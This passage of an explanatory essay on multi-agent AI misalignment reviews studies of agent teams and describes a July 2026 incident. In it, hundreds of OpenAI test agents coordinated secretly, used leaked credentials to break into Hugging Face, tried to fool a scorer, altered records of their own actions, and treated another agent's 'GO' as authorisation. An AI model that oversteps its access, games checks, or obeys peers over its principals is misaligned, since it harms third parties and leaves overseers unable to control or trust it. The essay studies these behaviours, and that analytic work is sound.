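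Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but the GPT models mostly showed none. Single GPT-4.1 agents already scored low on ethics, which left less room for teams to do worse, and GPT-5-Mini teams had trouble sending emails in the right format. The graders had also been applying principles written for Claude. When the researchers switched to a rubric drawn from OpenAI's published rules, they found differences in only some scenarios, including Loan Profit. Dividing work among aligned agents can make the result less ethical but doesn't always, so the bicycle maker would have to test its own team.

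### What the graders reward

The two consultancy scores are less independent than they look. The business value score depends partly on whether a proposal deals with the client's problem or turns to an easier, "more generic or ethical problem". An agent that declines to target poor borrowers therefore loses business points for the same decision that earns it ethics points. Proposals with the most aggressive timetables and the largest savings also score higher on business value. Some of the teams' advantage on that score therefore reflects the fact that they did what the client asked.

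The researchers also built a conflict between profit and ethics into the tasks. Partly for this reason, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), a review of new research, calls the absolute numbers "somewhat artificial", though it finds the emails that cut out objectors harder to dismiss. The conflict helps test whether a team observes a limit, because a limit makes no difference unless there is something to gain by breaking it. But the bicycle maker can't infer from the size of the gap how often its purchasing will present such a conflict.

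### When roles and facts get lost

The consultancy's agents often stuck too closely to their roles. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, studied nearly the opposite failure, in which agents ignore their roles and fall back on general habits from training. In their model, an agent has to infer its role from its context:

P(role | context) ∝ P(context | role) × P(role)

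If the context provides little evidence about an agent's role, the agent acts mostly on habits that all the instances share, so agents with different roles act alike. Suppose a solver and a verifier choose different actions with probability at most δ. When their roles call for different actions, the probability that at least one of them is wrong is then at least 1 − δ.

Ye and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to a team of three agents. One was to solve the problem, another to check the solution without solving the problem again, and the third only to format the answer. An AI judge found that pairs of agents did equivalent work in 58.3 per cent of comparisons, and that only 34.2 per cent of turns fitted the agent's role. When the model the agents ran on reviewed the team's work, it tended to give high ratings even to failures. A small model trained separately to find the decisive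 mistake was more useful, and its feedback cut the share of equivalent work to 29.5 per cent. This suggests why a reviewer with the same weights as the worker may add little.

Ye and colleagues model the agents' behaviour and make no claim about what language models represent internally, although their term for the agents' general habits, "proxy utilities", suggests hidden goals. A verifier that solves the problem again is doing the wrong job, and its team may well get the wrong answer. On a set of physics problems, GPT-4o scored 82.4 per cent alone and 61.8 per cent as a team. Unlike a goal, these failures don't push the team towards any particular outcome.

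Teams can also overlook facts that only some members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two investments. The evidence they all had favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the better one. With most of the models, groups chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of cases, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always did. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent. The task involved no ethical limit, which suggests that a team can lose an ethical concern raised by only one member without being particularly indifferent to ethics.

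When agents lose facts in passing information to each other, the result can resemble a cover-up. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an experiment in which five agents at a simulated service company dealt with an outage at a medical customer. The finance agent's note mentioned "release timing" but omitted the decision to withhold an approval. Engineering shortened the note further, and operations updated the official record from engineering's version. The billing system then showed a stopped clock, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit. All five agents received the decisive evidence in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. A single agent in the same scenario didn't make the mistake.

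The experimenter had tried several other scenarios first. The agents stayed cautious when the test was plainly about whether they would lie about the cause. When they all worked from one shared memo, the setting was too simple to test for drift. Lost information explains this pattern better than a shared wish to deceive, although a careful deceiver might also hold back when the test was obvious.

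A single agent doesn't always behave well either. In a small pilot in 2025, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 look after ten survivors of a simulated plane crash on an island, either as one agent or as a team of three. The single agent took command, imposed a hierarchy on the survivors and appointed a deputy. The teams sometimes left hard choices to the survivors, such as who should get water first, but their agents also manipulated people and contradicted each other about who was still alive. Each setup had only three runs, and the instructions may have encouraged the single agent to act without consulting anyone, so the pilot is mainly a reason not to treat a single agent as the ethical standard in every setting.

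### The business goal with its limits removed

In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the organisations had a business goal from the start, because the researchers assigned one. A single agent and a team differed mainly in what restrained them:

single agent: maximise business value within ethical limits

team: maximise business value with some of those limits missing

Any agent that knows what the client wants and tries to provide it has a matching motive, so this doesn't require a goal that no agent holds. The transcripts show how the limits were lost.

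Further runs, with prompts telling the agents to ignore ethics, support this interpretation. On the sepsis task, single agents still refused to discharge patients in life-threatening ways, while teams were more willing to. But on two consultancy tasks, about hospital costs and interest-free credit, some proposals were both effective and ethical, which would be surprising if the teams had developed a preference for harm. Even the plan to defend the loans to regulators can be explained without a hidden purpose. The bank had asked for strategies it could defend against accusations of predatory lending, and agents that recognised an ethical problem often responded by adding this kind of documentation.

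The treatment of objectors is harder to dismiss as evidence of a goal. A system with a goal finds ways round obstacles, and leaving critics out of the emails removed an obstacle to the profitable plan. But an agent with a revenue forecast to finish may simply write to whoever can help. Researchers could separate these explanations by having one agent raise ethical objections and another complain just as persistently about formatting. If colleagues left out both, they were probably avoiding distractions, but if they left out only the ethical critic, they were protecting the plan, and researchers could then test whether any individual agent had that aim. Shen and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and for now the assigned goal, pursued with fewer limits, explains their results well enough.

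The bicycle maker can check for missing limits by adding the signature rule to every worker's instructions. If the workers then send large purchases to the manager, the team had probably just lost track of a limit.

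## Group outcomes that no agent aims at

Suppose the firm adds the signature rule to every worker's instructions and the manager still gets almost nothing to sign. The purchasing assistant may be steering towards that result, or the workers' interactions may keep producing it, as commuters produce a traffic jam at the same junction every evening. The jam is stable and easy to predict, but if the council opens a second road, nobody tries to bring the jam back.

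### The rerouting test

If the usual route to an outcome is blocked, a group with a system-level goal should find another, while a group without one would do so only by accident. At the bicycle maker, the workers bypass the manager by splitting orders. The firm could test for such a goal by having its suppliers refuse split orders but leaving open an urgent-repair form that needs no signature. If ordinary purchases start to arrive on that form, the assistant may have found a second route.

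The workers may also have picked the form because it is fast. To rule this out, the firm needs a comparison in which the form is just as fast but the manager sees it:

rerouting effect = P(workers use the form | it avoids the manager) − P(workers use the form | the manager sees it)

If the difference is close to zero, avoiding the manager plays no part in the choice. If it is large, something is influencing the choice in that direction, and the firm can test whether individual instances are motivated to avoid the manager.

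The instances must be able to find the second route, because a group that wants something but sees no way to get it also fails the test. Recovery along the old route doesn't count as a pass, since even a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, though it never climbs over the rim to reach lower ground outside. The test is related to the causal definition of a group agent, which also depends on how a group responds to changes, but the test takes less work to apply.

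### How pairs of agents settle on one letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of 24 agents playing the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In each game, two randomly drawn agents each choose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group, so no agent has any reason to seek agreement across the population. The groups still settled on a single letter out of the ten available, usually within about 15 rounds.

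To find out which letter wins, the researchers cut the choice to Q and M.

| Model | Single agents choosing M with no memory | Groups settling on M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split, yet most groups ended on M. The result for Claude is the weakest, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 8 per cent of the time.

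The preference for M comes from how the agents respond to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeats a letter that has just matched and almost always switches after a mismatch. After one game these habits still leave Q and M about even, but two mismatches in a row break the tie. An agent that played M against Q, and then Q against M, chooses M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, the same history leads to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third game agents choose M 56 per cent of the time overall, and the lean feeds on itself:

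more agents play M → more matches on M → more memories of success with M → more agents play M

So the agents are unbiased only while their memories are empty. Each one already reacts to certain histories with a bias, and a tester could find it by giving those histories to a single instance.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agreement is spontaneous. They argue that the rules of the simulation favour it, and that models may recognise a coordination game from their training data and reproduce the known result. When they showed the prompt to a range of models, most identified the type of game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models were asked whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population,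 every answer was one opponent. It adds that a memorised script wouldn't explain why a few agents that always play the other letter can overturn a consensus. In one group of 48, a single such agent was enough. Whoever is right about the training data, there is no sign that any agent was trying to get the whole group to play M.

### How group size changes the outcome

Largely the same researchers then varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). Calling a language model for every move would have been too expensive, so they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word in a pair after each of the 1,365 possible memories, and ran simulations from these records. They used eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman".

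Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one. GPT-4o agents start out neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favour "African" more strongly as they grow:

| Agents in the group | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

Interaction between agents can also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". A firm that tested five agents and then deployed ten could get the opposite of its test result.

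In a group of three, the first few matches fill every memory, so luck largely decides which word wins. In a group of a thousand, lucky runs for one word and the other roughly cancel out, and a slight lean in the agents' responses has time to build up. Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with the equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting one with memory j. In most cases the equation has two equilibria, one for each word. Either only one is stable, or both are stable and the usual starting point leads to the one for the favoured word. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery* (2026) asks whether a consensus among models reflects reasoning, bias or chance. In these simulations, the consensus depends less on chance and more on bias as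 the group grows.

The "misalignment" in the title means only that a group's choice differs from what its members prefer individually. Flint and colleagues say this doesn't correspond directly to a conflict with human values.

### How conformity traps a group

Agents in the naming game meet one partner at a time, but in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), each agent sees the whole group. Fifty agents each hold one of two opinions. At every step, one agent chosen at random reads a list of the others' opinions and picks one of the two. It has no memory, even of its own last choice. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from abortion policy to pizza versus pasta.

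Nearly all the results fit one curve. Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. With c for the strength of conformity and b for the model's own bias towards A,

P(agent picks A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[c(m + b)])

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Take c = 2 and b = 0.2. If the group is evenly split, an agent picks A 69 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group supports B, the same agent picks A only 8 per cent of the time. Each agent that gives in to the majority makes it look larger to the next one. A group that starts there settles with about 94 per cent supporting B, although every member leans towards A.

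A group can stay trapped like this if c is greater than 1 and the bias is weak enough:

|b| < √(1 − 1/c) − (1/c) × artanh √(1 − 1/c)

For c = 2 the limit is about 0.27. With a bias of 0.3, the group would always drift back to A.

The simulations largely matched the formula's predictions. Given a choice between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, groups running on Gemma 3 27B always moved to self-identification when they started evenly split. When 90 per cent started with biological sex classification, virtually all the groups stayed with it. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running on the same model always returned to renewable energy. Gemma could get trapped on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. Larger models in the same family tended to conform more. The wording of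 the prompt also shifted the estimates, so a model that gets trapped on a pair under one prompt may not under another.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach if its members started evenly split, so even a group stuck on pasta can count as misaligned. The experiment shows that a majority can override what the members favour, but it does not show that the members' own opinions were good.

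### Two agents that would each wait alone

The agents in these experiments choose words or opinions. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study a choice closer to the bicycle maker's problem, whether to let a human decide. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it is willing to let humans correct it or shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this for one agent in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human, who either approves the action or switches the agent off. The action is worth some amount u to both of them, and switching off is worth nothing. The human knows u but the agent doesn't, which gives the agent a reason to wait for the human's decision.

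Humans also make mistakes. In Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, the human approves with probability

P(approve) = e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more errors. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and one worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent's beliefs about u follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and spread σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits when

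|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects the action to be worth 0.48 waits, because it values waiting at about 0.49. If it expected 0.6, it would act without asking. If the human were more error-prone, with β = 2, the limit would fall to 0.25, and the agent that expects 0.48 would also act without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the decision more generally as depending on the agent's confidence in its own judgement and in the human's.

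An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), showed that designers can get agents to defer in particular games with several players. Agrawal and colleagues ask when a group is guaranteed to defer if each of its agents would defer on its own. They call a group corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, waiting by everyone must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Second, no agent in any equilibrium would rather act or switch off than wait.

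If the effects of the two actions add up, an agent that would defer to the human when alone also defers when there is a second agent. Suppose the second agent has already acted, with a result worth u₂. If the first agent waits, the human chooses between u₂ and u₁ + u₂. The options differ by u₁, as they would without the second agent, and the human's odds of choosing each one depend only on that difference. The first agent therefore has the same reason to wait as it would alone. The proof works for any number of agents and any beliefs with well-defined averages.

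The paper's example of failure is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by one agent. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, 40 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second, so together they are worth

0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂

Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Both estimates have a spread of 1, and β = 1. Each agent would wait if it were acting alone. The table shows the value each agent expects from each combination of choices, with agent 1's value first.

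| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 does better by acting too. The only stable pair of choices is for both to launch their campaigns without waiting for the human to decide. An agent that acts prevents the human from running only the other agent's campaign, which it expects to lose money.

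The rule for a single agent explains the switch if u is replaced by what an agent's action adds to the other's. When agent 2 is acting, agent 1's campaign adds

(0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Agent 1 expects this to be worth 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. The variance of that value, the square of the spread, is only 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.16. The shared budget has made agent 1 much less uncertain about the effect of acting without reducing the expected gain much, so it no longer sees enough reason to ask.

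A group of corrigible agents is therefore not always corrigible. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge". For example, if running both actions brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action expects to add 0.55, and stops waiting. They report similar failures for several other ways of combining the actions. But the model assumes that agents choose at the same moment, can't talk to each other, and know each other's beliefs. In the advertising example, both agents also started close to the limit of 0.5. The theorem shows that deference can fail this way, but not how often it would in real teams.

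### What happens when the usual route closes

None of the four studies ran the rerouting test, but their results and models indicate how it would turn out. The naming game is the easiest case because *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reused the recorded responses from the study of group size and changed which agents could meet. "Tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5 per cent of runs when any GPT-4o agent could meet any other, but "short" won at least 94.5 per cent when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. The agents and the available words were the same, so a group steering towards "tall" could still have reached it. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. That consistency isn't evidence of a goal either, since a constant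 leaning in each agent would produce it.

Even the agreement itself needs no common aim. In a related game, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, measured how often a listener accepts a word it already knows (π) and one it doesn't (φ). For two competing words, their simplified theory predicts that a group moves towards agreement when

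3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

A listener that accepts only known words scores 2, and one that answers at random scores −0.5. These scores are for single replies and don't measure anything the group is trying to do.

De Marzo and colleagues came closer to a test when they added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. On gender and sex, the group moved to the stubborn agents' opinion and stayed there. If it had been steering towards its original opinion, it was now free to return. Perhaps it had acquired a new goal, but then it should keep the new opinion even without the usual support for it, which is the list of other agents' opinions. If the researchers showed every agent a false, evenly split list, the fitted curve predicts that most would go back to the opinion they favour. On renewable energy, the group recovered even after 225 stubborn agents had come and gone, but it did so through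 the same individual bias as before, like the marble in the bowl.

In the advertising example, the outcome to test is the human's loss of control. If the firm removes the agents' power to override the human, they can only wait or switch off, and both do best by waiting. If the firm instead leaves the override in place and gives each campaign its own budget, so that the effects add up, both agents again wait, whereas a pair trying to escape oversight would keep overriding the human.

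A goal has to be more than a state that a group reaches from many starting points and holds against disturbance. If that were enough, the marble would have a goal too, and the word would no longer help to predict anything. Calling these outcomes motivations would lead the firm to expect resistance and new routes where the models predict neither. The advertising agents come closest to having a group motivation, because each has a component motive, which is to stop the other campaign from running alone. Either might pursue that motive in another way, such as asking the human to cancel its rival. But the pair has no motive to escape the human. Both agents expect more from waiting together (0.39 and 0.40) than from acting together (−0.10 and 0.10), so they don't even prefer the outcome to mutual waiting.

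None of the four outcomes should therefore be called a motivation of the group. In the cheating that spread among coding agents, by contrast, each affected agent worked out its own way to pass the test. But agents that can only choose a word or press a button have few other ways to reach the same outcome. Agents with tools and shared notes have many more, and one of them might notice a habit of the group and start to defend it.

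### Harm without a goal

A human's loss of control over a budget is just as real when no agent intended it. Such outcomes can also be harder to detect than a shared aim. Each advertising agent would pass a test in which it faced the choice alone, and a monitor reading its messages for signs of a plot would find none. Evaluators can test a single instance with every possible history when it chooses between two words and remembers five games, but not when its context holds months of emails and notes.

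The damage can be ordinary. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. At the bicycle maker, ten workers might keep using an overpriced carrier because each sees the others using it. If a fraudulent supplier had started the habit by briefly adding a few agents of its own, the habit might continue after those agents were removed.

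Such an attack can succeed with control of only a few agents. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, attackers typically had to control 3 per cent of the agents to overturn a convention if they took the best connected ones, 16 per cent if they chose agents at random, and 35 per cent if they took the least connected. The firm should therefore watch most closely the instances that the others consult most, such as the orchestrator.

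Replacing one worker would do little to prevent any of these outcomes, because a new instance would meet the same majority or share the same budget. The firm has to change how the instances affect one another, for example by having each worker choose before it sees the others' choices. A group with no goal at stake won't try to get around the change, but the change still has to remove the cause. Giving the advertising agents separate budgets, for instance, would restore their deference only if the two campaigns didn't also compete for the same customers.

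## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a case of group motive

The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 were trying to break into software. They had command lines, and some could run for days, which gave them many ways to get around an obstacle. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

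*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasons. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' step-by-step reasoning. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The investigators noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access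 to the research model, so they couldn't rerun an agent with one message changed, as Vaid did with coding agents that cheated.

### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. Some of the flaws can't be used in this way, which makes those tasks impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The ratio between the two groups is

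(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced the test, and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their string called themselves "poisoned". Finding a general way to fool the scorer became the main project on the board. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the string.

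On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face online. The agents hoped to find records of other test runs there that would show how the scorer worked. When they got into the company's systems the next day, hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent took part. The investigators had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one reason possible per agent.

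| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the scorer was the main reason. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, but the lead is so large that the scorer would still be the most common main reason even with moderate errors. Nearly every agent that joined wanted something it thought would help it pass, although many had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face would provide it.

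### Evidence of a shared project

The project didn't depend on any one agent. The agent that founded the board was stuck on an impossible task. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of findings so it could take over the research. The successor thanked its "predecessor" and skipped the work already done.

It then became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

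The agents also developed rules for the things they shared. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner wasn't answering. Another member looked up how agents had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and, when no one objected, put its own copy in place. The owner later thanked that agent and held back its own changes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

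Coordination often failed, though. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause.

The strongest evidence of a system-level goal is that the agents kept changing their approach. They tried to replace the software they had to attack, to alter the records of their own actions, and to tamper with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents lost interest in it when it revealed little about the scorer, and by 13 July the remaining agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. Trying one route after another towards the same result is the behaviour that the rerouting test is meant to detect. But almost every member also had a motive that matched the group's goal, since it wanted a pass and thought it had to fool the scorer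 to get one.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents ran experiments that seem to conflict with that motive, because the experiments could crash the agent's own run or make its task impossible. They did this so that others could learn from the result. Many accounts call these experiments sacrifices. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that such language makes the agents sound too human. Here, "sacrifice" means only that an agent knowingly risked its own score to produce information for others.

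The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Its recruiter replied that the agent was poisoned and had no score to lose, whereas the result could save hundreds. The agent noted that its "gut" was against throwing away the remaining budget, but decided to keep its promise. It isn't clear whether it ran the experiment. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but agreed after reasoning that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero".

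Others refused to take such a risk. One agent was the first to propose that agents collect information from the scorer after finishing their runs, and it prepared to do this itself. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the experiment had more than a 10 per cent chance of spoiling its result and would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, and it called it off.

### Which motives fit the sacrifices

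A reward-seeker that cared only about its own score would behave like the agent that called off its experiment. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10 per cent chance of passing, and one can give up its chance to raise the other 99 to 15 per cent. A reward-seeker that did so would lose its 10 per cent chance and gain nothing. If it believed it had no chance of passing, it would lose nothing by helping, which fits the poisoned agents. But it would gain nothing either, so a pure reward-seeker in their position might just as well have stopped.

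*Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to supply the reason. Before anyone knows who will have to make the sacrifice, each agent does better by agreeing to draw lots:

0.99 × 0.15 ≈ 0.149 > 0.10

The argument in *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* works only for agents that are somehow committed in advance, because the agent that draws the short straw would still do better by backing out. After readers pointed out that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that consider only what their present choice will cause, the author conceded that the sacrifices were "a bit mysterious".

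Reward shared during training would explain more. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that OpenAI trained teams in which every agent received the sum of the team's scores. The same sacrifice would then pay very well:

99 × 0.05 − 0.10 = 4.85 extra passes

In July each agent had its own score, so on this account the agents were repeating a habit that had been rewarded in training. OpenAI used team rewards years earlier for agents that played video games, but it hasn't said whether it used them for this model.

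Some of the other classes fit better than others. A training saint that wanted to exploit the software through the stated flaw would have had no reason to fool the scorer. A misgeneralised model fits better. If training rewarded teamwork, the model may have come to value helping any agent it meets, much as Carlsmith's coin collector comes to value gold cupcakes. A fitness-seeker that wanted to be chosen for deployment had little to gain from crashing its own run.

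Schemers with a common long-term goal would readily sacrifice one instance for the others. But they would also have had good reason to hide from humans, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents did. The agents worked hard to deceive an automated scorer while stating their plans openly in their reasoning. The investigators' searches could have missed subtler cases, especially because about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked as experiments.

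A kludge of two motives, one to get a pass and another to help peers, fits best. It would explain why one agent protected its score and others didn't, depending on how much each thought it had to lose. A kludge can be made to fit almost anything, but this one can be tested, because training could weaken one motive and leave the other. OpenAI now plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If its next models cheat alone as often as before but no longer join in with others, that would support there being two separate motives.

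OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym and found that its standard product scaffold and system prompt could reduce the rate of such compromises more than a hundredfold.

### Three readings of the group

The simplest reading is correlated reward-seeking. Hundreds of agents with nearly the same weights met the same obstacle, drew the same wrong conclusion about the scorer and wanted the same information. They would have had reason to cooperate even if none cared about the others. Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that used it were alike from the start.

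OpenAI puts more weight on trained deference to peers. It trains models to delegate work to subagents and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes rare cases in which agents without the tool found other ways to communicate during training. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, serious cases such as sharing data rose sharply.

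OpenAI believes that this habit generalised from training with the collaboration tool. The explanation is plausible, but a rise during training doesn't show which part of the training caused it. A comparison with a model trained without the tool would provide better evidence. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

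In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent deferred to another agent even on whether an action was authorised. The first agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that nobody had authorised this, and it paused. The other agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

The third reading is that the group was itself an agent. *Liquid intelligence* proposes treating the collective as "one fragmentary agent powered by many AI models". On this view, a model that reads another model's text may adopt it as part of its own work, unless the text conflicts with what the model is doing. The post calls this an unproven hypothesis. The mechanism is similar to deference, but the group-agent reading adds that the group has a goal, which helps predict what its members will do next.

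The readings predict different behavior when agents join or leave, and when an agent's own task no longer gives it a reason to take part.

| Reading | Agents leave and others arrive | An agent has already solved its task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated reward-seeking | The project lasts while enough agents are stuck on similar tasks | It submits its answer and stops helping |
| Trained deference | Newcomers take on whatever work they are given, and work stalls without coordinators | It keeps helping if others ask |
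| Group agent | Others fill the empty roles and the goal stays the same | It keeps serving the group's goal, even unasked |

### What happened when agents left

OpenAI accidentally carried out something like a swap test. Agents had been using an earlier message board since May. On 6 July, the company erased that board when it rebuilt the software store to deal with what it thought was an ordinary security problem. Testing resumed on 7 July with new agents, and by the next evening they had built another board in a different way. The model was the same and the notes were blank, so the tendency to form such a group must have come largely from the weights or the situation. It would be odd to say that the same group agent survived the change, since none of its members or records did.

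The next break came early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. All eleven agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were among them. Activity on Hugging Face then fell steeply, as the deference reading predicts, but the attack had produced little of use by then, which would have discouraged reward-seeking agents too.

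Other agents took over some roles. On 13 July a different agent became an important coordinator, and it probably introduced signed messages. A later wave of agents found the board and adopted the signatures. OpenAI reports that agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters on 19 July. This continuity is consistent with a group agent, but also with new agents that had the same weights, faced the same problem and read instructions left by earlier agents.

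The evidence that some agents helped others with nothing left to gain is harder to explain as correlated reward-seeking. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* cites an interview in which Cotra said that some agents had solved their tasks legitimately and still helped the others. The investigators also saw no free-riding, though selfish agents should have let others take the risks. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own task.

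Deference doesn't explain everything either. A reader replying to *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* points out that if agents were just following instructions, their sacrifices should depend on pressure from recruiters, whereas agents trained on a shared reward should weigh the benefit to the group. Both patterns appeared in the incident. Recruiters arranged many of the experiments that required sacrifice, but the first agents to send back information about the scorer volunteered, and some described this as altruistic.

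Two experiments could better distinguish the readings. Researchers could convince a similar group that the scorer checks only the final string. Reward-seekers would then hand in their answers and leave, while a group that had come to value access for its own sake would carry on. Researchers could also post an assignment that served an unrelated purpose. Deferential agents would tend to accept it, while a group agent should reject it as a distraction. For now, similar motives, a trained habit of cooperation and a shared written memory explain most of what happened. "Group agent" is a useful shorthand for the division of labour, but the idea hasn't yet predicted anything that the other two readings can't explain together.

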